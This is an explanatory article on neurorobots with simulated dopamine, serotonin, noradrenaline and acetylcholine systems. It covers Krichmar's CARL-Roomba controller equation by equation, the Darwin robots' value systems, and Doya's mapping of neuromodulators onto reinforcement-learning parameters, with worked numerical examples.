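# Neurorobots with simulated dopamine, serotonin, noradrenaline and acetylcholine systems

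## What neuromodulators do, and what a neurorobot is

A neurorobot is a physical robot controlled by a simulated nervous system. Some of these systems also simulate neuromodulators, the chemicals that shift a whole brain from one mode of working to another. The best-known of these come from the laboratory of Jeffrey Krichmar, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, Irvine. *A neurorobotic platform to test the influence of neuromodulatory signaling* (Krichmar, 2013) describes a trial in which a small floor robot drives around a dark plywood pen with an object in the middle. Two minutes in, the lights come on for ten seconds. The robot stays near the walls and its charging dock until long after the lights go off. About ninety seconds after the flash, its laser detects an object twice in quick succession, and the robot drives out to the centre.

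The delay came from a number in the robot's software, which Krichmar calls the tonic level of serotonin. The flash raised the number, which then fell gradually over the next minute or so. While it was high, the robot was more likely to follow walls and look for the dock, which Krichmar labels "anxious" behaviour, than to cross open space and approach objects, which he labels "curious". The reasons for putting such a number in a robot, and for naming it after a brain chemical, come from neuroscience.

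### Four chemicals from a few small places

Most signals between neurons pass from one cell to one other across a synapse. The first cell releases a transmitter into a gap some tens of nanometres wide, and the second responds within about a millisecond. Neuromodulators spread through a whole region and change how the neurons there respond to their other inputs and how they learn. The four that matter for these robots are dopamine, serotonin, noradrenaline and acetylcholine.

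Dopamine (DA) comes mainly from two neighbouring clusters of cells in the midbrain, the ventral tegmental area and the substantia nigra. Their axons (the long fibres that carry a neuron's output) run to the prefrontal cortex, the amygdala, the hippocampus and above all the striatum, a deep structure involved in movement and choice. Neuroscientists usually tie dopamine to reward, especially to the gap between the reward an animal expected and the reward it got. But Avery and Krichmar (2017) point out in their review, *Neuromodulatory Systems and Their Interactions*, that dopamine neurons also respond to new or striking events that have no reward value. Krichmar's robot relies on this link with novelty. An object in the laser's view counts as something that might be worth a risk, and it drives the dopamine unit.

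Serotonin (5-HT) comes from the raphe nuclei in the brainstem and reaches almost all of the forebrain. Researchers connect it with avoiding harm, anxiety, and waiting for a larger reward instead of taking a small one, though it isn't obvious that this patience is the same function as the other two.

Noradrenaline (NA, or norepinephrine in many papers) comes from the locus coeruleus, a thin strip of cells in the brainstem, and reaches nearly all of the brain except the basal ganglia, the group of structures that includes the striatum. It is usually associated with alertness and the response to surprise. Acetylcholine (ACh) reaches the cortex and hippocampus from the basal forebrain and is usually associated with attention and forming new memories. It also has other sources, including local cells in the striatum, and it carries signals from nerves to muscles. In a robot model, "the acetylcholine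 system" means the projections from the basal forebrain, so it leaves out much of what acetylcholine does in the body.

These nuclei are tiny, yet they can change what the whole brain is doing. According to *Locus Coeruleus in Non-Mammalian Vertebrates* (2022), the locus coeruleus has 10 to 20 noradrenaline cells in a zebrafish, about 3,000 in a rat and up to 50,000 in a human, or roughly one neuron in a million.

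A single neuromodulatory axon can reach many cells partly because it can divide many times and release its transmitter at many points along its length. Dopamine axons take up an estimated 3% of the volume of the striatum. *Mechanisms of neuromodulatory volume transmission* (Özçete, Banerjee and Kaeser, 2024) reviews another reason, called volume transmission. Most release points of dopamine, serotonin and noradrenaline axons do not face a partner cell across a synapse, so the transmitter diffuses outwards and acts on nearby cells that have the right receptors. For serotonin in one part of the cortex, the average distance from release point to receptor is about 8 micrometres, more than a hundred times the width of a synaptic gap.

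Most neuromodulator receptors change how strongly a cell reacts to its other inputs, rather than simply making it fire. A small signal of this kind can change the outcome of a great deal of processing without carrying any of the detailed information being processed. Avery and Krichmar describe an example from work by the neuroscientist Michael Hasselmo and colleagues, in which acetylcholine shifts the balance between inputs from the senses and the connections that cortical and hippocampal cells make among themselves, without changing the wiring. When acetylcholine is high, the sensory inputs gain relative strength and the brain stores new memories. When it is low, the internal connections dominate and the brain retrieves or consolidates old ones.

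The picture of a chemical broadcast is probably too simple, though. Colangelo, Muñoz and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative anatomy and biophysical modeling of ascending neuromodulatory systems*, measured the fibres in a patch of young rats' sensory cortex and used the measurements to build a detailed simulation. The fibres were sparse, yet activating them had a large effect on the simulated network, which fits the account above. But the timing of acetylcholine's effects matched release at synapses better than diffuse release. Biologists have argued for decades over how much of this signalling is diffuse and how much is point-to-point, and they haven't settled the question. Krichmar's robots are built as if the signal were broadcast, with one dopamine unit standing for the entire dopamine system.

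### Bursts and background levels

Neuromodulator cells fire in two main ways. A phasic response is a brief burst triggered by an event, and the tonic level is the slowly changing background activity that outlasts the event. Dopamine neurons normally fire 0.2 to 10 times a second, and an event can trigger a faster burst of three to ten impulses. Serotonin neurons have a slower background rate of 0.03 to 3 impulses a second, with bursts of up to 17 a second.

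A phasic response can determine a robot's immediate action, such as going to the wall when there is a flash. A tonic level can bias its behavior for the next minute, so that the same bump against an obstacle leads to retreat at one time and exploration at another. The floor robot in the opening scene needed both, because a burst alone would have ended long before the ninety seconds were up.

In brains, tonic and phasic activity interact. *Absolute measurement of fast and slow neuronal signals with fluorescence lifetime photometry* (2025) points out that the effect of a dopamine burst depends on how many receptors the background level has already occupied. In the locus coeruleus, phasic bursts disappear when tonic firing is too low or too high, and animals do best at a task when it is in between.

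A tonic level may also not exist in the form that the models assume. Özçete and colleagues argue that the steady background of dopamine in older measurements, around 2 nanomolar, is likely an artefact of instruments that average over long times and large volumes. At the scale of a receptor, there are local sparks of very high concentration that fade within milliseconds. A robot's tonic variable, a single number that decays smoothly, therefore models the averaged reading. It may still be a fair summary of something slower that happens inside the receiving cells, but it is not a measured concentration.

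### One chemical, one job?

Roboticists have good reason to want a single function for each neuromodulator, because a controller needs definite parts. Avery and Krichmar describe two such schemes. In Krichmar's 2008 paper, dopamine signals that something is good, serotonin makes an animal avoid risks, noradrenaline keeps it vigilant and acetylcholine controls how much effort it puts into paying attention. The neuroscientist Kenji Doya instead matched the four to the parts of a learning algorithm: dopamine signals errors in predicted reward, serotonin sets how heavily to discount delayed rewards, noradrenaline controls the balance between exploring and exploiting, and acetylcholine sets the speed of learning.

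The schemes overlap on dopamine but differ on much of the rest, and Avery and Krichmar say both are too simple. Dopamine's effects depend on which of its receptor types it reaches. Acetylcholine increases attention to a stimulus through one pathway and decreases it through another. All four systems play some part in attention and detecting novelty, and they also affect one another.

There is some basis for assigning different jobs to different neuromodulators. *Dopamine and serotonin differentially associated with reward and punishment processes in humans*, a 2025 meta-analysis, concludes that the two chemicals alter distinct processes in human learning, despite large differences in method between the studies it pools. A controller with one unit per chemical and one job per unit is a deliberately crude hypothesis about this division of labour.

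### Model neurons, weights and the sigmoid

In the simpler robots, a model neuron is a number that the program recalculates at every time step. The number represents the neuron's activity, roughly its firing rate, on a scale from 0 (silent) to 1 (as active as possible). Each connection into the neuron has a weight. To find the new activity, the program multiplies each sending neuron's activity by the weight of its connection and adds up the results. Connections with positive weights excite the receiving neuron, and those with negative weights inhibit it.

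The sum could be any number, so the program passes it through a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that converts it to a value between 0 and 1. In the standard form, a sum of zero gives 0.5, a large positive sum gives nearly 1 and a large negative sum gives nearly 0. For example, if a neuron has one input at activity 1 with weight +2 and another at activity 0.5 with weight −1, the sum is 1.5 and the sigmoid converts it to 0.82.

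If a simulated neuromodulator now doubles every weight, the sum becomes 3 and the activity rises to 0.95. A second neuron whose inputs had come to −1.5 drops from 0.18 to 0.05. The gap between the two neurons grows from about 0.64 to about 0.9, although neither has received new information about the world, and a program that acts on the most active neuron will choose more decisively. One number changes the effect of many connections at once, much as a small nucleus shifts the mode of a large brain.

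### What makes a robot a neurorobot

Krichmar (2010), in *Neurorobotics*, gives four properties of a neurorobot. It carries out a behavioural task, is situated in a real-world environment, and can sense and act on that environment. It also has a simulated nervous system that controls its behaviour and has a design that reflects the brain's architecture and dynamics "at some level".

The second property rules out a nervous system that exists only in a computer simulation, and Krichmar gives two reasons for this. First, simulation introduces bias. A programmer who gives a vision model a computer-generated object has already decided where the object ends and the background begins, whereas a model that sees a wall through a camera has to work that out itself. Second, real surroundings are noisy and varied in ways that would take enormous effort to simulate, and a robot encounters them without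 that effort. Even in a bare plywood pen, the bump signal goes off so often that the controller has to damp it.

The words "at some level" cover such a wide range that calling a machine a neurorobot gives almost no idea of how much biology is in it. The range includes Darwin X, an earlier robot that Krichmar worked on, with about 100,000 model neurons arranged after the hippocampus and the areas around it, and the robot in the opening scene, which has twelve model neurons.

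People build neurorobots to test theories of the brain and to make better robot controllers. Building a complete working model forces its designer to fill in details that a verbal theory can skip, and to make them consistent with each other. The model also allows experiments that can't be done on animals. Krichmar and Hwu (2022) observe in *Design Principles for Neurorobotics* that the researcher has access to every part of the artificial brain for as long as the robot runs, and can disturb any of it. As for controllers, animals cope with novelty, threat and distraction far better than most robots do, and copying some of the mechanisms they use might help robots cope better too.

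How well a robot performs and how well it tests a biological hypothesis are separate questions that are easy to confuse. *Going Beyond the “Synthetic Method”* (Datteri, Chaminade and Romano, 2022) discusses a robot with a mechanism that its builders thought bats might use to avoid obstacles by echo. The robot avoided obstacles badly, but the result was scientifically useful because it let the builders reject the hypothesis in that form. For the test to work, the robot had to implement the proposed mechanism correctly, but it did not have to resemble a bat in any other way.

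By contrast, a robot football team at the Neurosciences Institute in California produced excellent engineering that tested no theory of the brain. Its large robots sensed too slowly to catch a moving ball, which bounced off before they could react. According to Krichmar and Hwu, the team solved the problem by fastening a hoop of plastic tubing around the robot's body at the right height. A robot that behaves like an anxious mouse falls between the two cases. The resemblance is some evidence for a theory, but a quite different mechanism could produce the same behaviour, so it is weaker evidence for a theory than the bat robot's failure was against one.

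Krichmar came to this work through that same institute, which he joined in 1999. The group there, led by the biologist Gerald Edelman, was already well into its Darwin series of robots. Darwin VII, with some 20,000 model neurons, followed in 2000 and Darwin X in 2005, according to Krichmar's memoir of the field, *Neurorobotics* (2018), and the publication list in his *Curriculum Vitae*. In 2008 he moved to the University of California, Irvine, and set up the Cognitive Anteater Robotics Laboratory, or CARL. The university's announcement, *I, CARL* (2008), introduced the lab's first robot, also called CARL, which Krichmar built with Brian Cox, a former Hollywood animatronics engineer. The robot had more than 50,000 model neurons and nearly two million connections, and a $300,000 grant from the National Science Foundation was to pay for experiments on its simulated neuromodulators. CARL-Roomba,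 the twelve-neuron robot in the plywood pen, appeared in print in 2013.

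## Three jobs a simulated neuromodulator can do

"Simulated dopamine" can refer to at least three different things in a robot's software. It can be a teaching signal, a number that changes the strengths of connections after something good or bad happens. It can be a setting of a learning algorithm, such as how fast it learns. Or it can be a switch between behavioural modes, which changes what the robot does right now and needs no learning. The Darwin robots used simulated neuromodulators as teaching signals, CARL-Roomba uses them mostly as mode switches, and CARL, which came in between, seems to have done some of both.

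These jobs are easy to confuse because the chemical's name stays the same, and real dopamine may well do more than one of them. The formulas make the differences easier to see.

### The teaching signal

The standard teaching signal comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the "agent") learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. For each situation s, the agent keeps an estimate V(s) of the total reward it can expect from there on. Later rewards count for less in this total because each step of delay multiplies a reward by the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1.

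When the agent moves from situation s to the next situation s′ and receives a reward r on the way, it can check its estimate:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The first two terms, the reward and the discounted value of the new situation, add up to what the move turned out to be worth. The last term is what the agent had expected. The difference, δ, is the temporal-difference error. The agent then adds αδ to V(s), where α is the learning rate, so the estimate rises if the move went better than expected and falls if it went worse.

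Suppose a light comes on at unpredictable moments, and one step later the agent always gets a battery worth 10 points. The first time, V(light) is 0 and the battery produces an error of 10. With α = 0.1, V(light) rises to 1. After many repetitions, V(light) is close to 10 and the battery produces an error of about zero because the agent expects it. The light now produces an error instead, because the agent expects almost nothing before it comes on. With γ = 0.9, that error is δ = 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. If the light comes on but no battery follows, δ is −10 at the step when the battery was due.

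Many dopamine neurons in the midbrain behave much like the prediction error δ. *Lifelong Reinforcement Learning via Neuromodulation* (Lee, Liebana and colleagues, 2024) describes the theory that these neurons fire above their baseline rate when a reward is better than predicted, at baseline when it matches the prediction, and below baseline when it is worse. This is why many models use δ as their simulated dopamine signal.

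Dopamine activity doesn't match δ perfectly, though δ can still be a good way to train a robot. Besides the neurons' response to novelty, Avery and Krichmar list two problems. Dopamine neurons respond to reward-predicting stimuli so quickly that the prediction probably can't have come from the prefrontal cortex, its expected source. And when experimenters deplete an animal's dopamine, the animal performs tasks worse but its learning stays largely intact, which is hard to reconcile with the theory that dopamine drives learning.

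Edelman's group called the part of a robot that produces a teaching signal the "value system". Krichmar and Röhrbein, in *Value and Reward Based Learning in Neurorobots*, describe such a system as a basic assumption about what is good and bad for an agent. A designer has to build this assumption in, because a robot with no preferences has no teaching signal to learn from.

Darwin VII, which Krichmar and Edelman presented in 2002, was a wheeled robot with a camera, microphones and a gripper. *Learning in and from Brain-Based Devices* (Edelman, 2007) describes its task. The robot drove around a black enclosure containing 6-centimetre metal cubes of two kinds. Some had stripes on top, gave off a 3.9 kHz tone and conducted electricity well. Others had white blobs, gave off a 3.3 kHz tone and conducted poorly. When the robot picked up a cube, its gripper measured the conductivity, and the software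 treated strong conductivity as a good taste and weak conductivity as a bad one. At first only taste could trigger a response, so the robot picked up both kinds equally often. It had to learn to approach cubes or back away from them on sight or sound.

The teaching signal came from a small group of model neurons, area S, that either taste could activate. The program spread the signal over nine simulation cycles of about 200 milliseconds each, with a peak in the fifth and sixth cycles, around a second after the taste. It then multiplied the weight changes in the connections from the visual and auditory areas by this signal.

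Unlike δ, this value signal has the same sign for a bad taste as for a good one. The robot could still learn to avoid things because its built-in reflexes determined which connections the signal strengthened. A bad taste had already activated the motor units for backing away, so the connections from "blobs" to "back away" grew stronger. The formula also doesn't subtract a prediction, so even a fully expected taste would still produce a teaching signal.

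Edelman's group trained seven "subjects" on this task, which shared one body and one overall brain plan but started with different random connections. After ten presentations of each kind of cube, the subjects responded correctly more than 90% of the time. Krichmar (2002), in *Machine Psychology*, adds that they came to categorise objects in similar ways, although the pattern of changes in connection strengths was highly individual. A learned behaviour may therefore be hard to infer from a single wiring diagram, in a robot or an animal.

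The visual and auditory areas also had adjustable connections to area S. With experience, the sight of a cube could activate the value system before the robot tasted anything, which the group called acquired value. This resembles the way δ moves from the battery to the light, but the mechanism is different. *Plasticity in value systems and its role in adaptive behavior* describes a test of acquired value in an earlier robot, Darwin V. When the experimenters disabled acquired value, the robot could still learn to avoid an object, but the avoidance faded quickly. With acquired value intact, Darwin V could also learn in two stages, first rejecting an object by sight and then on hearing a sound that reliably came before the object appeared.

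Edelman points out that Darwin VII's memory did not reflect sequences of events. The later Darwin X had to find its way around, and the group did use a temporal-difference error for it. Darwin X searched a 16-by-14-foot room for a "hidden platform", a disc of reflective black paper that its camera couldn't distinguish from the floor but an infrared sensor could detect at close range. The program compared the activity of area S with its activity 13 cycles earlier. It strengthened recently used connections if activity had risen and weakened them if it had fallen. When the robot was on the platform, a reward of 1 replaced the current activity in this comparison, so the connections changed less if the robot already expected the platform. Hitting a wall also weakened connections.

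Edelman reports that median search time fell from 532 seconds over the first four trials to 224 seconds over the last four, across nine subjects with 16 trials each. Within a few years, the same group used the term "value system" for both an unsigned signal that enabled learning for a limited time and a signed prediction error. The group compared area S to the brain's neuromodulatory systems in both cases.

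In the same year as Darwin VII, Olaf Sporns and William Alexander built a robot whose teaching signal was much closer to δ. *Neuromodulation and plasticity in an autonomous robot* (2002) describes its model of parts of the dopamine and noradrenaline systems. The robot had to learn the teaching signal too. As it experienced rewards, its simulated neuromodulatory system came to produce tonic and phasic signals that represented predictions and prediction errors. These included negative signals at the expected time of a reward that was late or didn't come. Darwin VII's value system could not have produced those because it could not go below zero.

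In Sporns and Alexander's robot, the signal influenced both the size and the direction of changes in the robot's connections (Chen, Hwu and colleagues, 2020, *Neurorobots as a Means Toward Neuroethology and Explainable AI*). After training with rewarding and unpleasant stimuli, the robot showed conditioned responses of both kinds. Sporns and Alexander also found that the neuromodulatory system developed differently in different environments. If this also happens in animals, two individuals with the same genes but different histories could have dopamine neurons that respond differently to the same event. A model with a fixed dopamine response would not reproduce that difference.

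### A setting of the learning rule

The update V(s) ← V(s) + αδ contains two numbers besides the reward and the estimates: the learning rate α and, inside δ, the discount factor γ. A third number, β, comes in when the agent has to choose what to do. A common method is the softmax rule, which gives each action a a probability that depends on its estimated value Q(a):

P(a) = exp(βQ(a)) / Σ exp(βQ(b))

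The sum runs over all available actions b. Programmers usually choose α, γ and β by hand or by trying many combinations. An animal has no programmer to set them, and Doya's 2002 scheme proposes that neuromodulators do it. Dopamine corresponds to δ, serotonin to γ, acetylcholine to α and noradrenaline to β, the "inverse temperature", which sets how strictly the agent sticks to the action with the highest estimate.

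In this scheme, only dopamine is a teaching signal. The other three neuromodulators adjust the settings of the learning system and carry no information about which action was good.

In Doya's scheme, serotonin sets the discount factor γ, and less serotonin means a lower γ. Suppose an agent can have 4 points now or 10 points after five steps. At γ = 0.9, the delayed reward is worth 10 × 0.9⁵, or about 5.9, so the agent waits. At γ = 0.7, it is worth 10 × 0.7⁵, or about 1.7, so the agent takes the 4 points. The preference switches at a γ of roughly 0.83. An observer who saw only the choices might call the agent with the higher γ patient and the one with the lower γ impulsive.

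In an example for noradrenaline, an agent uses the softmax rule to choose between two actions with estimated values of 1 and 0.5. At β = 1 it picks the better one about 62% of the time, so it still tries the other action often. At β = 10 it picks the better one 99.3% of the time. A high β is good when the estimates are right, but if they are wrong, or if the world has changed since the agent formed them, the agent will take a long time to find out.

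Simulated acetylcholine has a simpler job, which is to set the learning rate. If an agent expects 5 points and gets 10, a learning rate of 0.1 moves its estimate to 5.5 and a learning rate of 0.9 moves it to 9.5. The lower rate is better if the 10 was a fluke, but the higher rate is better if the rewards have really doubled.

Doya's group could try ideas of this sort on its Cyber Rodents, small wheeled robots that hunted for battery packs and could pass their programs to each other through infrared ports, a rough equivalent of feeding and mating. In some experiments, the group used artificial evolution to search for good values of settings such as the learning rate and the discount factor. These experiments showed that an automatic process can tune the settings, and that agents which have to survive on limited energy benefit from good ones. They hardly tested the chemical part of the proposal,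 because a Cyber Rodent would behave the same whether its discount factor was labeled "serotonin", "dopamine" or anything else. Evidence for the chemical labels has to come from experiments on people and animals, which Doya's group has since done for serotonin.

Other modellers also use neuromodulators to set learning parameters, but match chemicals to parameters differently. Avery and Krichmar cite one model in which serotonin sets the learning rate, α, and another in which noradrenaline does, so models have now assigned that role to three of the four chemicals.

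Lee and colleagues built the most direct recent descendant of Doya's scheme, an agent with no body that plays a gambling game. Several options pay out random amounts, and occasionally all the payouts change without warning. The agent sets α and β from two estimates of uncertainty, E and A. E is the uncertainty due to the agent's limited experience, which the researchers measured by training several copies of the learner and checking how much they disagreed. A is the randomness of the payouts, which experience cannot remove. The formulas are α = E/(E + A) and β = 1/E, with E in the second formula averaged over the available actions.

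If E is 3 and A is 1 for every option, the learning rate is 0.75 and β is about 0.33, so the agent learns fast and tries all the options. Once experience has reduced E to 0.1, the learning rate drops to 0.09 and β rises to 10, so the agent learns more slowly and explores less, without anyone adjusting it. Lee and colleagues report that their agent had an advantage over a plain softmax agent and a standard method that deliberately tries uncertain options, although the results varied a lot.

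Lee and colleagues also had to reverse the sign Doya gave to noradrenaline's effect on β. Doya argued from phasic activity. When an animal is engaged in a task, its noradrenaline neurons fire in strong bursts over a low background, so more noradrenaline should mean a higher β. Lee and colleagues argued from the tonic level, which is high when animals are distractible and explore, so in their agent more noradrenaline lowers β. Both readings have experimental support, so a description of rising noradrenaline is incomplete unless it specifies whether the bursts or the background increased.

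They left out serotonin because, in their view, the evidence does not converge on a single interpretation that would fit into a learning algorithm. *Mood Manifolds*, by Fumarola and Tan Ruan, does include it, as two "serotonergic" numbers. One controls how varied the agent's actions are, and the other controls how heavily it discounts threats. The agent also has a "dopaminergic" number that multiplies δ.

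That last choice gives dopamine a different job from the one it has in Doya's scheme. In the simple update above, multiplying δ by a number k has the same effect as multiplying the learning rate by k, because α × (kδ) = (αk) × δ. So in that update, what Fumarola and Tan Ruan label dopamine would be Doya's acetylcholine.

### A switch of behavioural mode

Krichmar's 2008 paper starts from the needs of an animal or robot that has to react before it has time to learn. It proposes a separate role for each neuromodulator, but also that a phasic burst of any of the four has the same effect on the rest of the brain, which is to make the organism decisive.

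In the proposed mechanism, a burst strengthens the connections that carry sensory input, relative to the recurrent connections by which brain areas sustain their own activity. It also strengthens the inhibition between competing options, so that one with a slight advantage clearly wins. Between bursts, recurrent activity has more influence, and behaviour depends less on what the animal is sensing. Hasselmo and colleagues had proposed a similar shift between external and internal information for acetylcholine, and Krichmar extends it to dopamine, serotonin and noradrenaline.

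A stripped-down formula (a simplification, not the equation in the paper) shows how this can change behaviour without any learning. Let D be the advantage of a new action over the current one:

D = m(s₁ − s₂) + (r₁ − r₂)

Here s₁ and s₂ are the sensory inputs for the new and the current action, r₁ and r₂ are the recurrent inputs, and m is the neuromodulator's effect on the sensory inputs. If the sensory inputs favour turning towards a light that has just come on by 0.5, and the recurrent inputs favour carrying on by 0.8, then at m = 1, D is −0.3 and the robot carries on. At m = 3, D is 0.7 and it turns. When m falls back to 1, the same inputs produce the old behaviour again.

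A high m, like a high value of Doya's β, makes an agent more decisive, so the two are easy to confuse. But β multiplies everything the agent takes into account, including its stored estimates. If the new action's total advantage is −0.3, a higher β only makes the agent more certain to carry on as before, whereas a higher m can reverse the choice. An experimenter could therefore tell the two apart by raising the neuromodulator's level when habit and sensory input favor different actions.

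The first robot to use this approach was CARL, sometimes called CARL-1 to distinguish it from its successors. *Neuromodulation as a robot controller* (Cox and Krichmar, 2009) presented neuromodulation as a way to control autonomous robots. In its account, neuromodulatory systems signal important events to the rest of the brain, so that the organism attends to the right object, ignores distractions and responds quickly.

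CARL had an aluminium shell with mouse ears, whiskers and a tail, and it drove around on a floor of 25 tiles that could light up in red, green, blue or magenta. New University's *CARL and the Brain* (2009) describes how, in late 2009, the robot looked for green tiles, avoided red ones and ignored the other two colours while the lights kept changing and moving. It had learned which colours mattered. In the training procedure UCI announced, the software gave CARL a reward signal when it saw one colour, such as green, and a simulated shock when it saw another, such as red. Blue and magenta were distractions.

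The mouse costume alluded to the rats behind the project. At the University of California, San Diego, Andrea Chiba, Douglas Nitz and Angela Yu were training rats to go to a flashing light for a Honey Nut Cheerio. Before the light came on, a rat in the middle of the arena would point its nose to where the light was most likely to appear, so the researchers could measure what it expected. Krichmar and Cox wanted CARL to do the same task so that they could record from its whole simulated brain. At the time of the newspaper's visit, CARL's brain had systems that responded to rewarding and punishing signals. It did not yet have the parts for focus and uncertainty, and the San Diego group was recording from the acetylcholine and noradrenaline systems to guide their design.

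CARL's simulated neuromodulators appear to have done two jobs. They taught the robot which colours were good and bad, as in Darwin VII, and sharpened its response to those colours once it had learned them. Krichmar credited this sharpening for CARL's ability to concentrate, and New University reports that the pair's earlier models had focused less well in a noisy, busy setting. The newspaper gives no scores for CARL or the earlier models, so it's hard to judge how large the improvement was or how much of it came from the sharpening.

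To separate the two effects, an experimenter could train the robot, freeze all its connections to prevent further learning, and then hold the neuromodulator's effect on the sensory inputs at its resting level. If the robot still went to green and ignored magenta just as reliably, the sharpening was doing very little. If it began to approach magenta tiles, the sharpening mattered in addition to what the robot had learned.

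### What happens when the level goes up

An experimenter could take a robot like CARL that has learned to seek green tiles and ignore blue ones, raise the variable labelled "dopamine" for one minute, and then let it return to normal. How the robot then responds to blue tiles would depend almost entirely on which job the variable has.

If "dopamine" is δ and the experimenter adds 1 to every error, little happens at first. But each time the robot crosses a blue tile, its estimate for blue rises, although the tile gives no reward. With a learning rate of 0.1, twenty crossings raise the estimate from 0 to about 0.88. The robot then keeps seeking blue tiles after the minute ends, until enough unrewarded crossings bring the estimate back down.

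In a model where "dopamine" multiplies δ, as in Fumarola and Tan Ruan's agent, the same experiment may show no effect. Once a robot has finished learning in a world with steady rewards, δ is close to zero, so doubling it has little effect. The experimenter would have to change the rewards during the minute to see a difference, which would be that the robot adjusted faster.

If the variable is a mode switch, the robot's behaviour changes straight away. It might turn towards every tile that lights up, including blue ones. When the level drops, the robot goes back to ignoring blue tiles, and it would behave no differently in a test the next day than if the experiment had never happened.

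Even the settings in Doya's scheme take effect at different speeds. Changing β affects the very next choice, but changing γ may take much longer to show, because an agent that stores its value estimates needs new experience to replace the ones it formed under the old γ.

The disagreement can also be about the direction of the effect. An experimenter might raise "serotonin" in an agent choosing between 4 points now and 10 points later. In Doya's scheme, where serotonin sets the discount factor, the agent becomes more willing to wait for the 10. In a controller like CARL-Roomba's, where serotonin drives withdrawal, the robot becomes more likely to head for the wall and collect neither. How the robot behaves is not evidence against Doya's agent, because the robot's "serotonin" does not set a discount factor.

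## The CARL-Roomba controller, equation by equation

CARL-Roomba's controller has twelve model neurons, five equations and a couple of dozen constants, which is small enough to write out in full. Krichmar built the robot on an iRobot Create, a programmable relative of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and added a laser range finder and a netbook that runs the simulation in Matlab. In each simulation cycle, which lasts about a second, the program reads the sensors, recalculates every neuron and sends a command to the motors.

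### Three events and four routines

The program reduces everything the robot senses to three yes-or-no events. An object event occurs when the laser detects something between 12 and 30 degrees wide and less than a metre away. A light event occurs when the average brightness of the netbook camera's image is above 50%. A bump event occurs when the robot's bumper touches something or the laser detects anything closer than 20 centimetres.

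The robot's behaviour comes from four ready-made routines, the behavioural states:

- **Wall follow:** the robot drives along the wall to its right.
- **Find home:** it moves in a random pattern until it picks up the infrared beam of its charging dock.
- **Open field:** it drives towards the most open area that the laser can find.
- **Explore object:** it drives towards the object that the laser has found.

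In the last two, the robot turns clockwise if it hits something. Wall follow and find home are demonstration programs that came with the Create. The simulated nervous system only chooses which routine runs and does not steer the robot. It could therefore be used with a very different machine, and Krichmar (2015), in *Cognitive Anteater Robotics Laboratory (CARL)*, suggests adding it to conventional control systems.

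### Twelve units and their connections

Three of the twelve units are event neurons, one for each kind of event. Each is 1 while its event is happening and 0 otherwise. Three more units, also one per event, represent acetylcholine and noradrenaline together and form the attentional filter. One unit represents dopamine and another represents serotonin. The other four are the frontal units, one for each behavioural state. Krichmar names the open field and explore object units after the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC), and the wall follow and find home units after the medial prefrontal cortex (mPFC).

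| From | To | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Object event | Dopamine | 0.5 |
| Light event | Serotonin | 0.5 |
| Bump event | Dopamine and serotonin | 0.5 each |
| Each event | Its own ACh/NA unit | 1 at first, then variable |
| Serotonin | Dopamine | −1 |
| Dopamine | Open field, explore object | 5 each |
| Serotonin | Wall follow, find home | 5 each |
| Open field, explore object | Dopamine | −1 each |
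| Wall follow, find home | Serotonin | −1 each |
| Each frontal unit | Every other frontal unit | +1 and −1 |

An object excites dopamine because it might be worth a risk, and a light excites serotonin because rodents usually prefer the dark. A bump excites both because it could be interesting or harmful, so the robot needs a way to choose its response. This is one practical reason for the inhibitory connection from serotonin to dopamine, which implements opponency. Dopamine has no connection back to serotonin.

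Each frontal unit inhibits whichever modulator drives it. For example, serotonin excites the wall-follow unit, which then inhibits serotonin. Krichmar interprets this loop as a signal to the modulator that the robot has dealt with the event. The version of the controller he published in 2012 lacked the loop, the opponency and the tonic levels.

Dopamine excites open field and explore object equally, so the wiring in the table doesn't make a robot that has just seen an object more likely to approach it than to drive into open space. Serotonin likewise excites wall follow and find home equally. The modulators determine whether the robot is bold or cautious, but random noise largely determines which behavior it chooses within each pair.

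### Equations 1 and 2: from inputs to activity

Equation 1 is the sigmoid, with one extra constant. If I is a unit's total input, its activity is

n = 1 / (1 + e^(−gI))

The gain g sets how steep the curve is. It is 2 for the dopamine, serotonin and frontal units and 10 for the ACh/NA units. An input of 0.5 gives an activity of 0.73 at a gain of 2 and 0.99 at a gain of 10, so the ACh/NA units behave almost like switches, while the others respond more gradually.

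Equation 2 adds up the input to unit i in cycle t:

Iᵢ(t) = b + Σⱼ nⱼ(t)wⱼᵢ(t) + p nᵢ(t − 1) + tonicᵢ(t)

The second term is the usual weighted sum. The baseline b is a constant input. The persistence p carries over part of the unit's activity from the previous cycle. The last term is the tonic level, which only the dopamine and serotonin units have.

| Units | Gain g | Baseline b | Persistence p |
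|---|---|---|---|
| ACh/NA | 10 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Dopamine and serotonin | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| Frontal | 2 | Random, between −1 and 0 | 0.25 |

The program draws a new random baseline for each frontal unit in every cycle. This is the controller's only source of randomness, though the sensors and the floor add a lot more.

A trial starts with tonic serotonin at 2 and tonic dopamine at 1. With no event, and leaving out the frontal inhibition for now, the serotonin unit's input is −1 + 2 = 1. Equation 1 then gives an activity of 1/(1 + e^(−2)), or about 0.88. Without serotonin, the dopamine unit's input would be −1 + 1 = 0 and its activity 0.5. Serotonin's inhibition lowers the input to −0.88 and the activity to about 0.15. The robot therefore starts each trial strongly biased towards caution.

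Equal tonic levels don't remove the bias either. With both at 1, serotonin's activity is 0.5, and its inhibition reduces dopamine's to about 0.27. Serotonin is still more active than dopamine in what Krichmar calls the "neutral state", which the robot settles into after a long interval without events.

A programmer can't implement Equation 2 exactly as Krichmar prints it. It uses the other units' activity in the current cycle, but the frontal units all feed each other, so there is no unit the program could calculate first. The program has to use their activity from the previous cycle instead, as Equation 3 does.

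### Equation 3: the gate

Equation 3 gives the frontal units a further input:

Iᵢ(t) ← Iᵢ(t) + A(t − 1) × [inhibition from other frontal units + input from dopamine or serotonin]

A is the summed activity of the three ACh/NA units. The weights in the brackets are −1 for each of the other frontal units and 5 for the modulator. All the activities are from the previous cycle, so a frontal unit reacts about a second after the event.

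Multiplying by A makes the filter act as a gate. When nothing has happened for a while, each ACh/NA unit has an activity of about 0.007, so A is about 0.02. Serotonin at 0.88 would then add only 0.02 × 0.88 × 5, or about 0.09, to the wall-follow unit's input. A new event raises its ACh/NA unit to 0.99, and the same serotonin level then adds about 4.4. The inhibition between frontal units also takes effect then, which helps one pair win clearly over the other.

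A is a single sum for all three events, so an object opens the gate for serotonin as much as for dopamine. The event determines when the robot may change its behavior, but the outcome depends on which modulator is more active at the time.

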